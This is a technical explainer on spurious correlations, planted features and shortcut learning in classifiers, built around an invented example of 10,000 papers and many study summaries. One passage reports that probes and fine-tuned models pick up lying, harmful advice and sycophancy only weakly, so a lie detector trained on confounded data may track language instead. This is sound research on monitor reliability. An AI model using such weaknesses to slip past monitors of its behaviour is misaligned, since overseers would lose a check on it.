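| Label generates feature | Share of texts whose inserted word matches the label | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause | Share of texts in which the signal Z differs from U | 0.01 and 0.10 | 1 |
| Selection | Share of kept texts in which Z fits the label | 0.70 and 0.90 | 0 |

### Reversing the correlation

The experiments used 100,000 book reviews labelled helpful or unhelpful, 127,600 news articles on four topics, and 87,533 descriptions of thrillers and romances. A fixed language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top. They compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, which minimises

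Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, Φ produces the classifier's scores, and w multiplies all of them. The second term is large when rescaling the scores would lower the loss in one of the environments. Suppose that in a balanced two-class task, a word matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. The correct log-odds based on that word are 2.2 in the first environment and 0.85 in the second. A classifier that relies on the word alone can't have the right scale for both, so the second term penalizes it.

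The next table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, then of invariant risk minimisation, on the reversed tests.

| Mechanism | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates feature | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

The gain from invariant risk minimisation is smallest for film plots with a hidden common cause (6.9 percentage points) and largest for film plots with label-generated words (58.1). The ordinary classifier's accuracy of 11.7% on a balanced two-class task is far worse than guessing, so it must have been following the inserted words. The invariant classifiers lost some accuracy on data where the correlation still held, because they relied less on a cue that worked there.

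These gains depend partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. They chose λ = 100 based on accuracy on reversed tests, which nobody could measure for a shift that has not happened yet. The corrupted labels also mattered, since in the search for λ, with clean labels and words generated from the labels, ordinary training reached 80.7% on the news articles and invariant risk minimisation only 73.3%.

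Figures from the same search conflict with the middle row of the table. The caption describes them as accuracies on the reversed tests, but for the hidden common cause they show higher values for ordinary training than for invariant risk minimisation at every λ and every level of label noise. The accompanying text says that invariant risk minimisation was consistently better, and the paper does not explain the difference. The results for the other two mechanisms are therefore more reliable.

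A designer who wants several environments must also choose which part of the process to vary. With a hidden common cause, U, Grunenwald and colleagues varied only how reliably the inserted word matched U. If they had varied the effect of U on the label, the label rule would have differed between environments, and there might have been no stable rule to find. Changing only how common U is does not change the label rule, but it can still change the best prediction, because a model given only the word has to infer U from it.

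Phua varies the strength of the correlation even more. Each spurious column has opposite correlations with the label in the two halves of the data, which cancel out when the halves are pooled. A learner can detect that the correlation is unstable by comparing the halves.

Selection can also change the strength of a correlation that occurs naturally. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled biographies of people in pairs of professions, such as attorneys and paralegals. In one training environment, 99% of the people had the gender more typical of their profession. In the other, 80% did, and in the test set, none did. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels. Average accuracy over ten pairs rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with invariant risk minimisation. For attorneys and paralegals, it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

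### Ten thousand papers

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with the invented papers. So far the tool has settled the label completely, which leaves a banner nothing to add. Suppose instead that the label agrees with "releases a tool" in 90% of cases, with the exceptions falling at random. There are 10,000 papers, half of them well-cited. After fixing the labels, the designer prints a banner on 4,000 well-cited and 1,000 obscure papers, choosing at random within each group. The expected counts are:

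| | Well-cited | Obscure | Share well-cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and banner | 3,600 | 100 | 97% |
| Tool, no banner | 900 | 400 | 69% |
| Banner, no tool | 400 | 900 | 31% |
| Neither | 100 | 3,600 | 3% |

As in the simpler version of the example, P(well-cited | banner) = 0.8 and P(well-cited | do(banner)) = 0.5. If a paper has a tool, observing a banner on it raises the probability that it is well-cited from 0.90 to 0.97, but printing a banner on it leaves the probability at 0.90.

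A classifier that has to give one answer for each row of the table does best by choosing the more common label, which is "well-cited" in both rows with a tool and "obscure" in both rows without one. The best classifier therefore follows the tool, and it is right 90% of the time however the designer assigns the banners. A classifier that uses only the banner is right 80% of the time on these papers. If the designer reverses the pattern, with banners on 1,000 well-cited and 4,000 obscure papers, the banner-only classifier's accuracy falls to 20%, because it is right only about the 1,000 well-cited papers with a banner and the 1,000 obscure papers without one.

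The best classifier predicts from the tool only because the tool is more reliable than the banner. If the designer had put banners on 95% of the well-cited papers and 5% of the obscure ones, the most accurate classifier would predict from the banner. It would score 95% on papers with the same pattern and 5% on papers with the pattern reversed.

Even at 80%, the banner helps a model that outputs probabilities. Such models are usually trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct label. The lowest possible average loss is 0.325 using the tool alone and 0.252 using both features, so training encourages some reliance on the banner. If the banner's correlation with the label is then reversed, the model that uses both features still labels 90% of the papers correctly, so accuracy alone would not reveal that it uses the banner. Its average loss, however,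 rises to 0.582 because it is too confident about the papers it gets wrong. A real learning algorithm may rely on the banner more than the optimal model does, for instance because a banner is easier to detect than a sentence about a tool.

Comparing a model's predictions on papers with and without a banner can also mislead. A classifier that relies only on whether a paper has a tool predicts "well-cited" for 74% of the papers with a banner and 26% of the others, because banners are more common on papers with tools. The comparison has to be made among papers with the same label. Among well-cited papers, the classifier predicts "well-cited" 90% of the time with or without a banner.

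Veitch and colleagues prove that the right comparison depends on how the correlation arose. If a publicity campaign had produced it without affecting who releases tools, a classifier that did not use banners would predict "well-cited" equally often for papers with and without one, and comparing papers within each label would be misleading. A classifier unaffected by the banner must pass the right test, but passing does not prove that it is unaffected, because the banner can change predictions for individual papers in ways that cancel out on average. With a planted feature, the designer can check for such changes by adding or removing the banner on each page.

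### Balanced and absent controls

Suppose a classifier does badly on pages where the banner pattern has changed. It may have relied on the banner, or it may have trouble with pages that have one. To separate these explanations, designers train more models on control sets. In a balanced set, the banner is equally common under both labels, so the models train on pages with banners, but the banner doesn't help them predict citations. In an absent set, no page has a banner.

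Clark and colleagues built all three kinds from the same photographs of cats and dogs, so the sets differ only in their watermarks. Within each random split, they kept the training photographs out of all three test sets. The balanced set is necessary because a model's AUROC can drop on watermarked photographs even when the model hasn't learned a shortcut from the watermarks. Models trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on photographs without watermarks but 0.85 on test photographs with the 80/20 pattern, perhaps because the watermarks were unfamiliar. Models trained on the balanced set had no such drop.

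The same design works for a property of the whole image. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles, darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Models trained on the correlated images scored 0.97 on images with the same correlation, 0.64 on balanced images and 0.87 on images with normal lightness.

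A control can also be built into each example. Zhou and colleagues split each beer review in half and gave it a random label. In the first half, they changed every article to "a" for one label and "the" for the other. In the second half, they changed every article to a single word chosen at random. Each review then contained informative and uninformative articles that looked alike. In a second dataset, they swapped the roles of the two halves.

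Results are hard to interpret without the controls. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. In some of their datasets, an irrelevant word or date appeared in either 10% or 90% of the correct answers and in none of the incorrect ones. Accuracy on the real task was often lower at 90% than at 10%, but in several set-ups it was the same or higher. They had no dataset in which the pattern was absent or balanced, so they could compare weak with strong contamination but not measure how much either one reduced accuracy.

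At both of their levels, an answer containing the irrelevant word is always correct. The levels differ only in how many answers contain the word, so guessing from the word alone would be right 55% of the time at the lower level and 95% at the higher one. Percentages can obscure this difference, so a designer has to report both how often a planted feature appears and how often it agrees with the label when it does.

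### Reassigning labels at random

A model may not use the planted feature even when that feature correlates perfectly with the label. In an earlier benchmark of dog and bird photographs, the background always matched the animal. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on these photographs could classify them accurately from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so high accuracy did not show which the model was using.

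They solve this by weakening the link between the original features and the label before planting a new feature. For a task with two labels, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). Next, they plant a feature in each example based on its new label. A model whose expected accuracy exceeds the limit must be using the planted feature. For more than two classes, a matrix gives the probability of each new label for each original label, and its largest entry is the limit.

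The 10,000 papers can be seen as a case with r = 0.9, in which the designer started from a perfect rule and flipped a tenth of the labels. The best possible accuracy without the banner is 90%, and a banner that agrees with the label only 80% of the time can't raise it, so no accuracy score could prove that a classifier used the banner. At r = 0.5, the tool does not help predict the new label. If the designer then prints a banner on exactly the papers whose new label is "well-cited", a classifier can reach 100%, and any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the banner.

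A model could still beat the limit by luck on a finite test set, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. At r = 0.5, a model that ignored the planted feature would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of getting 190 of 200 test images right.

With complete reassignment (r = 0.5), releasing a tool no longer affects the label, so the model has no good alternative to the banner. Such a dataset is well suited to checking whether an explanation finds a feature that the model must be using, but it can't show which feature a model would use if it had a good alternative. To test that, the designer has to set r higher and measure reliance in some other way, such as by changing the banner and rerunning the model. Zhou and colleagues tried values of r from 0.5 to 1.

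### Filtering existing data

Designers who don't want to alter their examples can create the correlation by discarding some of them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. They kept reviews that mention ambiance only if the score was 3 or 4, and other reviews only if it was 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, the correlation was reversed. As a control, they trained another model on reviews without the correlation. Because the filter links ambiance only to a range of scores, a model still needs other information in the review to tell a 3 from a 4.

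Tags listing the topics each review mentioned, such as "food" or "ambiance", were added to the reviews to make the shortcut easier to learn. Another version was based on mentions of food, without the tags.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied a similar filter to the same collection. This left 4,038 examples for training and, for testing, 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. Filtering can remove many training examples when the feature and the label are not already related, but the discarded examples can be used to test a model on data where the correlation is reversed.

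The filter can be partial. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) describes a version of these reviews subsampled so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the outcome. An ordinary classifier's accuracy was 0.85 on the original data and 0.64 on the subsampled version.

Filtering can only use features that the data already contain, and those may affect the label. A reviewer who praises the ambiance may be giving a reason for the high score, so deleting the praise could lower the score that a reader would assign. The tone of a book review may influence how helpful readers find it, yet Grunenwald and colleagues treat the star rating as a shortcut in their selection experiment. Filtering strengthens these correlations but doesn't remove the effects. A banner printed after the labels are fixed can't affect them.

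The restaurant reviews come from CEBaB, a collection that can be used to check directly whether a feature affects the label. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes how annotators edited 2,299 original reviews to change one aspect at a time, for example by turning a positive opinion of the service into no opinion. The collection contains 15,089 texts in all, and five crowdworkers rated each one. If removing a comment about ambiance changes the ratings, then mentioning ambiance is not purely spurious.

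### Checking what else the insertion changed

If the designer fixes the labels before planting a feature, the feature can't affect the recorded labels, though the altered example may no longer deserve its label. A book review with "moon" before every "the" would probably get few helpful votes from new readers, but its recorded votes stay the same because readers cast them before the insertion. This mismatch is acceptable in a test of what a model relies on, as long as the genuine content remains readable and the designer doesn't claim that real readers would ignore the change.

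Some insertions alter the content more directly. To restrict correct answers to a range from 1 to 5, Shuieh and colleagues added an instruction to a word problem about baseball cards, telling the model to divide its result by 20. The new problem has a different correct answer and requires an extra step of arithmetic. Adding an irrelevant date can also turn a true answer into a false one. Having people or a program check the altered answers would catch such cases.

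In an image, the planted feature may cover something important. If a banner hides the sentence about the tool, the classifier loses its best evidence, and this happens to more of the well-cited papers than the obscure ones. The watermark of Clark and colleagues covers about 12% of the picture (1,983 of 16,384 pixels), but it is translucent. Models trained and tested on the balanced set did almost as well as those trained and tested without watermarks (0.89 against 0.90), so the watermark can't have hidden much that they needed.

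A translucent watermark can also help the model without carrying any information about the label. Suppose one pixel has brightness a + w, where a comes from the animal and w from the watermark, and another pixel has brightness w. Subtracting the second from the first recovers a. The second pixel is a suppressor, a feature that is independent of the label but helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature. In a balanced control, the watermark does not predict the label, but a good model may still use it. A designer can prevent this by printing the watermark in an empty margin.

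She should also check that the banner is not correlated with other features the model might use. Assigning banners at random within each label makes them about equally common on well-cited papers with and without a tool, as in the table of 10,000 papers. If she had put the banners on the best-designed pages, a model might respond to the design instead, and she would wrongly conclude that it used the banner.

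Finally, the model may already have learned associations with a planted feature. Grunenwald and colleagues replaced actors' names in film reviews with Morgan Freeman, mostly in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, mostly in negative ones. After ordinary training, accuracy was 75.9% on the original test reviews, 87.0% when the same reviews contained the name that matched their label, and 57.4% when they contained the other name, so the names clearly affected the output.

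With the strongest invariance penalty, the three figures were closer together, at 71.6%, 72.6% and 67.1%. But the model was about five points more accurate on positive reviews when they contained the supposedly negative name, Adam Sandler, than in their original form. The researchers suggest that DistilBERT may have had different associations with the two actors before the classifier was trained. A designer can test for this by training a classifier on reviews without planted names and checking whether its output changes when she swaps one name for the other.

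## Why models learn a loud feature

Among the 10,000 invented papers, the tool matches the label 90% of the time, and the banner matches it 80% of the time. These percentages are the features' predictivity, which is how often each feature alone gives the correct label. The best classifier therefore predicts the label from the tool, but a trained one may not. Predictivity doesn't depend on how the features look on the page, so the designer could print the banner as a pale line or a thick red strip on the same papers without changing it.

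Loudness is how strongly a feature shows in the input when its predictivity is held fixed. The red strip, for example, is louder than the pale line. Availability is how easily a given learner picks up the feature. Louder features are usually more available, but availability also depends on the learner and on how the input encodes the feature. Salience is how much a feature stands out in one input, whatever the model learned. A red strip is more salient on a plain white page than on a page full of red diagrams. This matters for explanation methods that tend to highlight conspicuous regions.

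### Amplification and nesting

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, introduced the distinction between predictivity and availability, and built datasets in which they could set the two separately. Each example starts as a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. The procedure draws each number from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on +μ when y is +1 and on −μ when y is −1, so the number's sign can be used to guess the label. Predictivity is the probability that this guess is right, and it rises with μ, from 0.8 at μ = 0.84 to 0.9 at μ = 1.28.

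The learner never receives the hidden numbers themselves. The procedure spreads each one over a list of 100 values,

e = α w z

where w is a random direction of length 1. The amplification α sets how much the feature changes the input, so it is a form of loudness. The procedure can also pass the list through several layers of a random neural network. The number of layers is the nesting depth, and a deeply nested feature takes more computation to recover. The sum of the two lists is the input.

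To find out which feature a trained model used, Hermann and colleagues gave it 900 probe inputs covering all combinations of the two hidden numbers evenly. With the model's decisions ŷ coded as +1 and −1, their measure amounts to

reliance = ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| ) / n

where n is the number of probes. A model that uses only the shortcut scores 1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. Some use of the shortcut can be statistically justified, so they subtracted the reliance of the best possible classifier and called the remainder the shortcut bias.

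The main experiments used an eight-layer network with ReLU units and a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive but had a higher amplification, the network relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification, it did so even when the shortcut was less predictive, as in one setting where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification. In that setting, the ideal classifier, given by the formula for the best linear rule, gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

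Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Networks with ReLU or tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) had a larger bias than linear networks, which were relatively unbiased. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When amplification was equal, the networks favoured a feature with no extra layers over a deeply nested one.

Hermann and colleagues then used the hidden numbers to generate images, each containing a circle and a square. Each shape's colour represented one feature, and its size set how many pixels that feature occupied. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle when it was four times as large as the square, even when the circle's colour was less predictive than the square's.

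They found the same pattern in photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the bird was 99% predictive and they varied the predictivity of the background. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey raised accuracy on those images. The first two changes reduce the background's area, much like printing a thinner banner. Turning the background grey also removes information, so the improvement could reflect lower predictivity as well as lower availability.

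### One step of training on the papers

The effect of loudness already appears in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Let t be +1 for a paper with a tool and −1 for one without, let b be the same for the banner, and let y be +1 for "well-cited" and −1 for "obscure". The input contains t and ab, where a is the loudness of the banner. The classifier computes a score

s = w_T t + w_B (ab)

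and gives "well-cited" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss on a paper is ln(1 + e^(−ys)).

Training starts with both weights at zero, so every paper gets a probability of one half. At that point, the gradient of the average loss for each weight is minus half the average of y times the corresponding input. The tool agrees with the label in 90% of papers and disagrees in 10%, so the average of yt is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For the banner, the average of yab is a(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6a. A step of size η therefore gives

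w_T = ½η × 0.8 and w_B = ½η × 0.6a

The score multiplies each weight by its input again, so the contributions of the tool and the banner are in the ratio

0.8 : 0.6a²

Loudness affects a feature's contribution to the output twice, because a larger input produces a larger change in the weight, and the weight then multiplies that larger input. The banner's contribution exceeds the tool's once a is above about 1.15. At a = 3, the tool's contribution and the banner's are in the ratio 0.8 to 5.4, so the classifier follows the banner on every paper where the two disagree, even though the banner carries no more information than it did at a = 1.

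### What further training changes

If training continues until the loss stops falling, this advantage disappears. The designer assigned the banners at random within each label, so the log-odds from the two features add. The tool contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the banner ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, with a positive sign when the feature is present and a negative sign when it is absent. Logistic regression can reproduce these values exactly at any loudness by giving a louder banner a smaller weight.

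| Loudness a | Tool : banner after one step | Final weight of banner | Tool : banner at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 : 0.6 | 1.39 | 2.20 : 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.8 : 2.4 | 0.69 | 2.20 : 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.8 : 5.4 | 0.46 | 2.20 : 1.39 |

The loss has a single minimum, so training converges to it. When the tool and the banner disagree, the fully trained classifier follows the tool, but it still uses the banner to adjust its confidence.

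Stopping training early can preserve the effect of loudness. For a given error, the banner's contribution changes a² times as fast as the tool's. At a = 3, with steps of size 0.1, the tool's contribution takes about 65 steps to catch up. With a louder banner it takes more, because the engineer has to use smaller steps to keep the banner's weight from overshooting.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours loud features. A banner three times as loud needs only a third of the weight to make the same contribution, and because the penalty is proportional to the squared weight, it is a ninth as large. With a penalty of (λ/2)(w_T² + w_B²) and a = 3, the banner outweighs the tool once λ exceeds about 0.11. Practitioners often use values nearer 0.0001, which would make almost no difference in this example. But this example has only two features and plenty of data, and models with many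 inputs and fewer examples can benefit from a stronger penalty.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed that case for linear regression. In their data the label depends only on the core features and random noise, so the spurious features add no information about the label once the core features are known. They measured spurious learning by replacing an example's core features with unrelated ones and checking whether the output still varied with the original label. The expected amount of spurious learning was zero when the regression had no penalty and more examples than input dimensions.

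Adding a penalty introduced some spurious learning. As the penalty grew, spurious learning rose at first and then fell, because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output. Under further conditions, including enough data, the penalty with the lowest loss on ordinary test data provably lies in the range where spurious learning is still rising. An engineer who tunes the penalty on an ordinary test set will therefore choose a model with some spurious learning.

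Bombari and Mondelli also suggest why nonlinear models can keep the effect without an explicit penalty. They studied a wide network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the last layer. They proved that its predictions approach those of linear regression with a built-in penalty, which is larger when the units are more strongly nonlinear. With tanh units the built-in penalty was about 0.05, and the model learned the spurious correlation. With nearly linear units it was about 0.005, and the model learned almost none of the correlation. In their experiments on coloured digits and photographs of boats and trucks, ordinary two-layer networks, in which both layers learn, also kept substantial spurious correlations without an explicit penalty. The theorem doesn't cover those networks, so it supports the explanation for them but doesn't prove it.

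### The kernel analysis

Another way to study the training of a wide network is through its neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the output for the other. If the kernel stays constant during training, which is approximately true of very wide networks, the outputs on the training set split into separate patterns called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue λ, and for squared-error loss the part of a pattern still to be learned after time t is proportional to

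e^(−ηλt)

The model therefore learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. When a pattern with λ = 1 has 37% of its error left, one with λ = 9 has about 0.01% left.

Hermann and colleagues used this kernel to compare two-layer linear and ReLU networks. They proved that the approximate kernel of a ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut when a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c, where a_s and a_c are the amplifications. With predictivities of 0.8 for the banner and 0.9 for the tool, this happens when the banner is more than about 1.5 times as loud as the tool. The threshold is a rough guide for real networks, because the proof assumes that examples within a class hardly vary and replaces the true kernel with a simpler one.

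In the same analysis, linear networks are unbiased, where bias means that rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function. Under the theorem's assumptions, a linear network can learn only one shape. This is compatible with the gradient step on the papers, because the learned function still multiplies each hidden number by a²μ, which contains the same squared loudness.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption that examples in a class are nearly identical. They modelled the training data as clusters in which most examples follow the shortcut and a few go against it, and analysed a linear network. The directions of the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut sooner. Loudness corresponds to the distance of a cluster's centre from the origin, and a greater distance also raises the eigenvalue.

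The larger clusters can also keep a greater influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight for cluster k has size

π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters each hold 45% of the data, two others each hold 5%, and all the distances are 1. With V = 1, the weight for a large cluster is 0.31 and for a small one 0.05. With V = 0.01 the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, which are almost equal. So the size of a cluster matters after convergence only if its members vary.

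This result is more about how many examples follow the shortcut than how loud it is. Lim and colleagues point out that moving a cluster's centre further out raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so a feature that the network learns quickly may not end up with the most influence.

Lim and colleagues also used the analysis to test an earlier explanation of shortcut learning. Researchers had blamed shortcuts on the tendency of networks trained with the usual classification loss to approach the solution with the widest margin between the classes. Lim and colleagues considered a remedy that penalises large outputs. As the penalty grows, the network's decisions approach those of a network trained with squared error, which can also depend on the shortcut. The tendency towards wide margins therefore can't be the only cause.

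For real networks, Lim and colleagues measured availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. When they planted a white patch in the corner of handwritten digit images, the patch became more available as its size increased from one pixel to seven by seven. In the bird photographs, labels that followed the network's shortcut were slightly more available than the true labels. With the usual loss, the average difference over five runs was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045, too noisy to establish much on its own. The difference was clearer for coloured digits, at 0.098 with a spread of 0.013.

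### Availability depends on the learner

The same feature can be available to one network and not to another. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on photographs in which most cats were dark and most dogs were bright. Starting from random parameters, the network relied on brightness. When it was first pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, it relied more on the animals, and the true labels became more available than brightness, even though brightness was equally loud in both cases. A designer who tests an explanation method on a pretrained model therefore can't assume that the model uses a planted feature just because a model trained from scratch did.

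Researchers have tried to define how easy a feature is to learn, independently of the learner. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several possible measures, including how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs, how few parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and how well a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. He used a measure that a designer can control exactly. Each feature is a string of bits, and its value depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. Longer strings make the feature harder to learn, and random errors make it less predictive.

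Paren compared a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a multi-layer perceptron, a simpler network in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The transformer was less affected by errors in a feature but more affected by the feature's length. The comparison is uneven because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

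In one test, five short features were each right 60% of the time and one longer feature was always right. If the short features' errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is right 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, a perceptron and a transformer both fitted the training data almost perfectly but struggled to use the longer feature once it was ten bits long, or fourteen bits when the short features had only two bits each. Training on fresh examples at every step improved the perceptron but often made the transformer worse. More data can therefore help one network find the better feature without helping another, at least within a fixed amount of training.

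### Testing where two features disagree

Suppose a designer trains a classifier only on papers that have both a tool and a banner, labelled "well-cited", and papers that have neither, labelled "obscure". Each feature alone then predicts the label perfectly. A rule based on the tool and a rule based on the banner give different answers only for papers that have one feature but not the other.

| | Banner | No banner |
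|---|---|---|
| Tool | Training: well-cited | Test |
| No tool | Test | Training: obscure |

If a paper has a tool but no banner, a classifier that relies on the tool predicts that the paper is well-cited, while one that relies on the banner predicts that it is obscure. The predictions are reversed for a paper with a banner but no tool. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise defines a shortcut by comparing two features, and uses performance on examples where they conflict to judge which one a model relies on.

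Counting answers can mislead if the classifier leans towards one label overall. A better measure uses ℓ, the log-odds that the classifier gives to "well-cited":

D = ½ [ ℓ(tool, no banner) − ℓ(banner, no tool) ]

If the score is a constant, plus or minus u for the tool and plus or minus v for the banner, the constant cancels and D = u − v. For the fully trained classifier in the earlier example, D is 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, so the tool contributes more than the banner. After one training step at a = 3, D is negative, so the banner contributes more.

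D measures how much the classifier relies on one feature relative to the other, so it is zero if the classifier uses both equally or uses neither. To measure reliance on the banner by itself, the designer has to compare papers that differ only in the banner, which requires all four cells of the grid.

Training on only two cells also means that full convergence no longer corrects for loudness. Every training example now has t = b = y, so each gradient step changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to a. If the weights start at zero, the contributions stay in the ratio 1 to a² however long training lasts. Convergence corrected for loudness in the earlier case because the tool and the banner disagreed on some training papers.

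### Thirty-seven features of text

A 2026 feature-strength study applied this two-cell design to pairs of text features. Its 37 features included Spanish versus English, code versus prose, the presence of a planted word, and whether a passage contained a false claim. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 could form a complete grid. For each of these, the researcher trained once on each diagonal of the grid, which made 1,326 contests. Language models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the intended features.

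The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two ways. Fine-tuning trained the whole model further to give the label, while probing left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations. Both used the same measure as D, the average log-odds in favour of one feature over the other in the two cells left out of training.

The results fitted a simple rule in which each feature has a single number for its strength, and the expected value of D for a pair is the difference between the two strengths, much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. To test the rule, the researcher left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the rest and predicted the missing result. The out-of-sample fit was 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probes, where 1 is perfect. The predicted winner was correct in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

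Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, and both appear throughout the passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If the lies in a training set were also in Spanish, a classifier meant to detect lying would probably detect Spanish instead. In a larger model (27 billion parameters), fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, especially harmfulness.

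For probes, a feature's strength closely followed the size of the difference it made to the model's average activations. The arithmetic is the same as for the banner. A simple probe trained on two cells points along the sum of the two features' activation differences, so in a cell where the features conflict, its result depends on the difference between the squared lengths of those two vectors. With fine-tuning, a feature's strength followed the size of its activation difference less closely, and the two methods' feature rankings agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63).

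The researcher also made the losing features more intense, for example by turning every sentence of a false passage into an extravagant lie. This moved fine-tuned models towards the losing feature by an average of 3.7 units of log-odds, and probes by only 0.22. Decisive fine-tuning contests had margins of 10 to 30, so the change rarely reversed them, but it reversed 58% of the near-ties. It reversed only one probe contest in 663. An extravagant lie is more obvious to a reader, but it apparently changes the model's average activations little more than a modest one does. Making a planted feature more conspicuous to people therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on it more.

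An AI system carried out most of these experiments from human designs, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The researcher's main worry was how the passages were generated. It is somewhat reassuring that the probe rankings for four other language models matched the original almost exactly on a sample of 100 pairs.

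A single strength score per feature also doesn't explain all the results. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. About 40% of the fine-tuning runs on closely matched features produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned. A designer who plants a feature can use its strength to guess what a model will learn, but has to run the off-diagonal test on each trained model to find out.

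## What a correct explanation would say

Suppose the off-diagonal test shows that a classifier follows the banner, but a heat map of one of its predictions highlights the sentence about the tool. The map agrees with the label rule, which depends only on the tool, but it is wrong about the classifier. So even a designer who knows how the labels arose can't judge an explanation until she decides whether it is meant to describe the label rule or the classifier.

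Most disputes about what makes an explanation correct are over whether it should describe the features that carry information about the label or the features that affect the classifier's output.

### Four cases

In *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) define a separate measure for each kind of description. Direct importance is the improvement in a model's predictions when one scrambled input is restored to its real values, so a feature has it only if the model uses that feature. Associative importance is the improvement when all the scrambled inputs are reconstructed as far as possible from one variable. It measures how much useful information that variable carries, even if the variable isn't one of the model's inputs. In their example, a model uses zip code and job experience but not ethnicity.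 If ethnicity is correlated with zip code, it has associative importance but no direct importance.

For the banner, there are four combinations:

| Banner and label | Classifier | Explanation of the classifier | Explanation of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Relies on the banner | Include the banner | Include the banner |
| Correlated | Ignores the banner | Leave it out | Include it |
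| Uncorrelated | Relies on the banner | Include it | Leave it out |
| Uncorrelated | Ignores the banner | Leave it out | Leave it out |

A banner that correlates with the label helps to predict it, so an explanation of the data includes the banner even though it is spurious. An author cannot learn from either kind of explanation whether printing a banner would make a paper well-cited.

A model can rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the label. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, the label is unrelated to both, and the model returns x₁ − x₂, which is always zero. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match between the copies and raises the average squared error from 1 to 3, so a method that scores features by shuffling them rates x₁ as important.

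Whether a feature is informative also depends on what else is known. A noisy copy of the tool feature would predict the label by itself but add nothing for someone who already knew the tool feature's value. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor, who may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with a disease, or whether measuring it is necessary when other markers are available. They point out that no single score can answer both questions.

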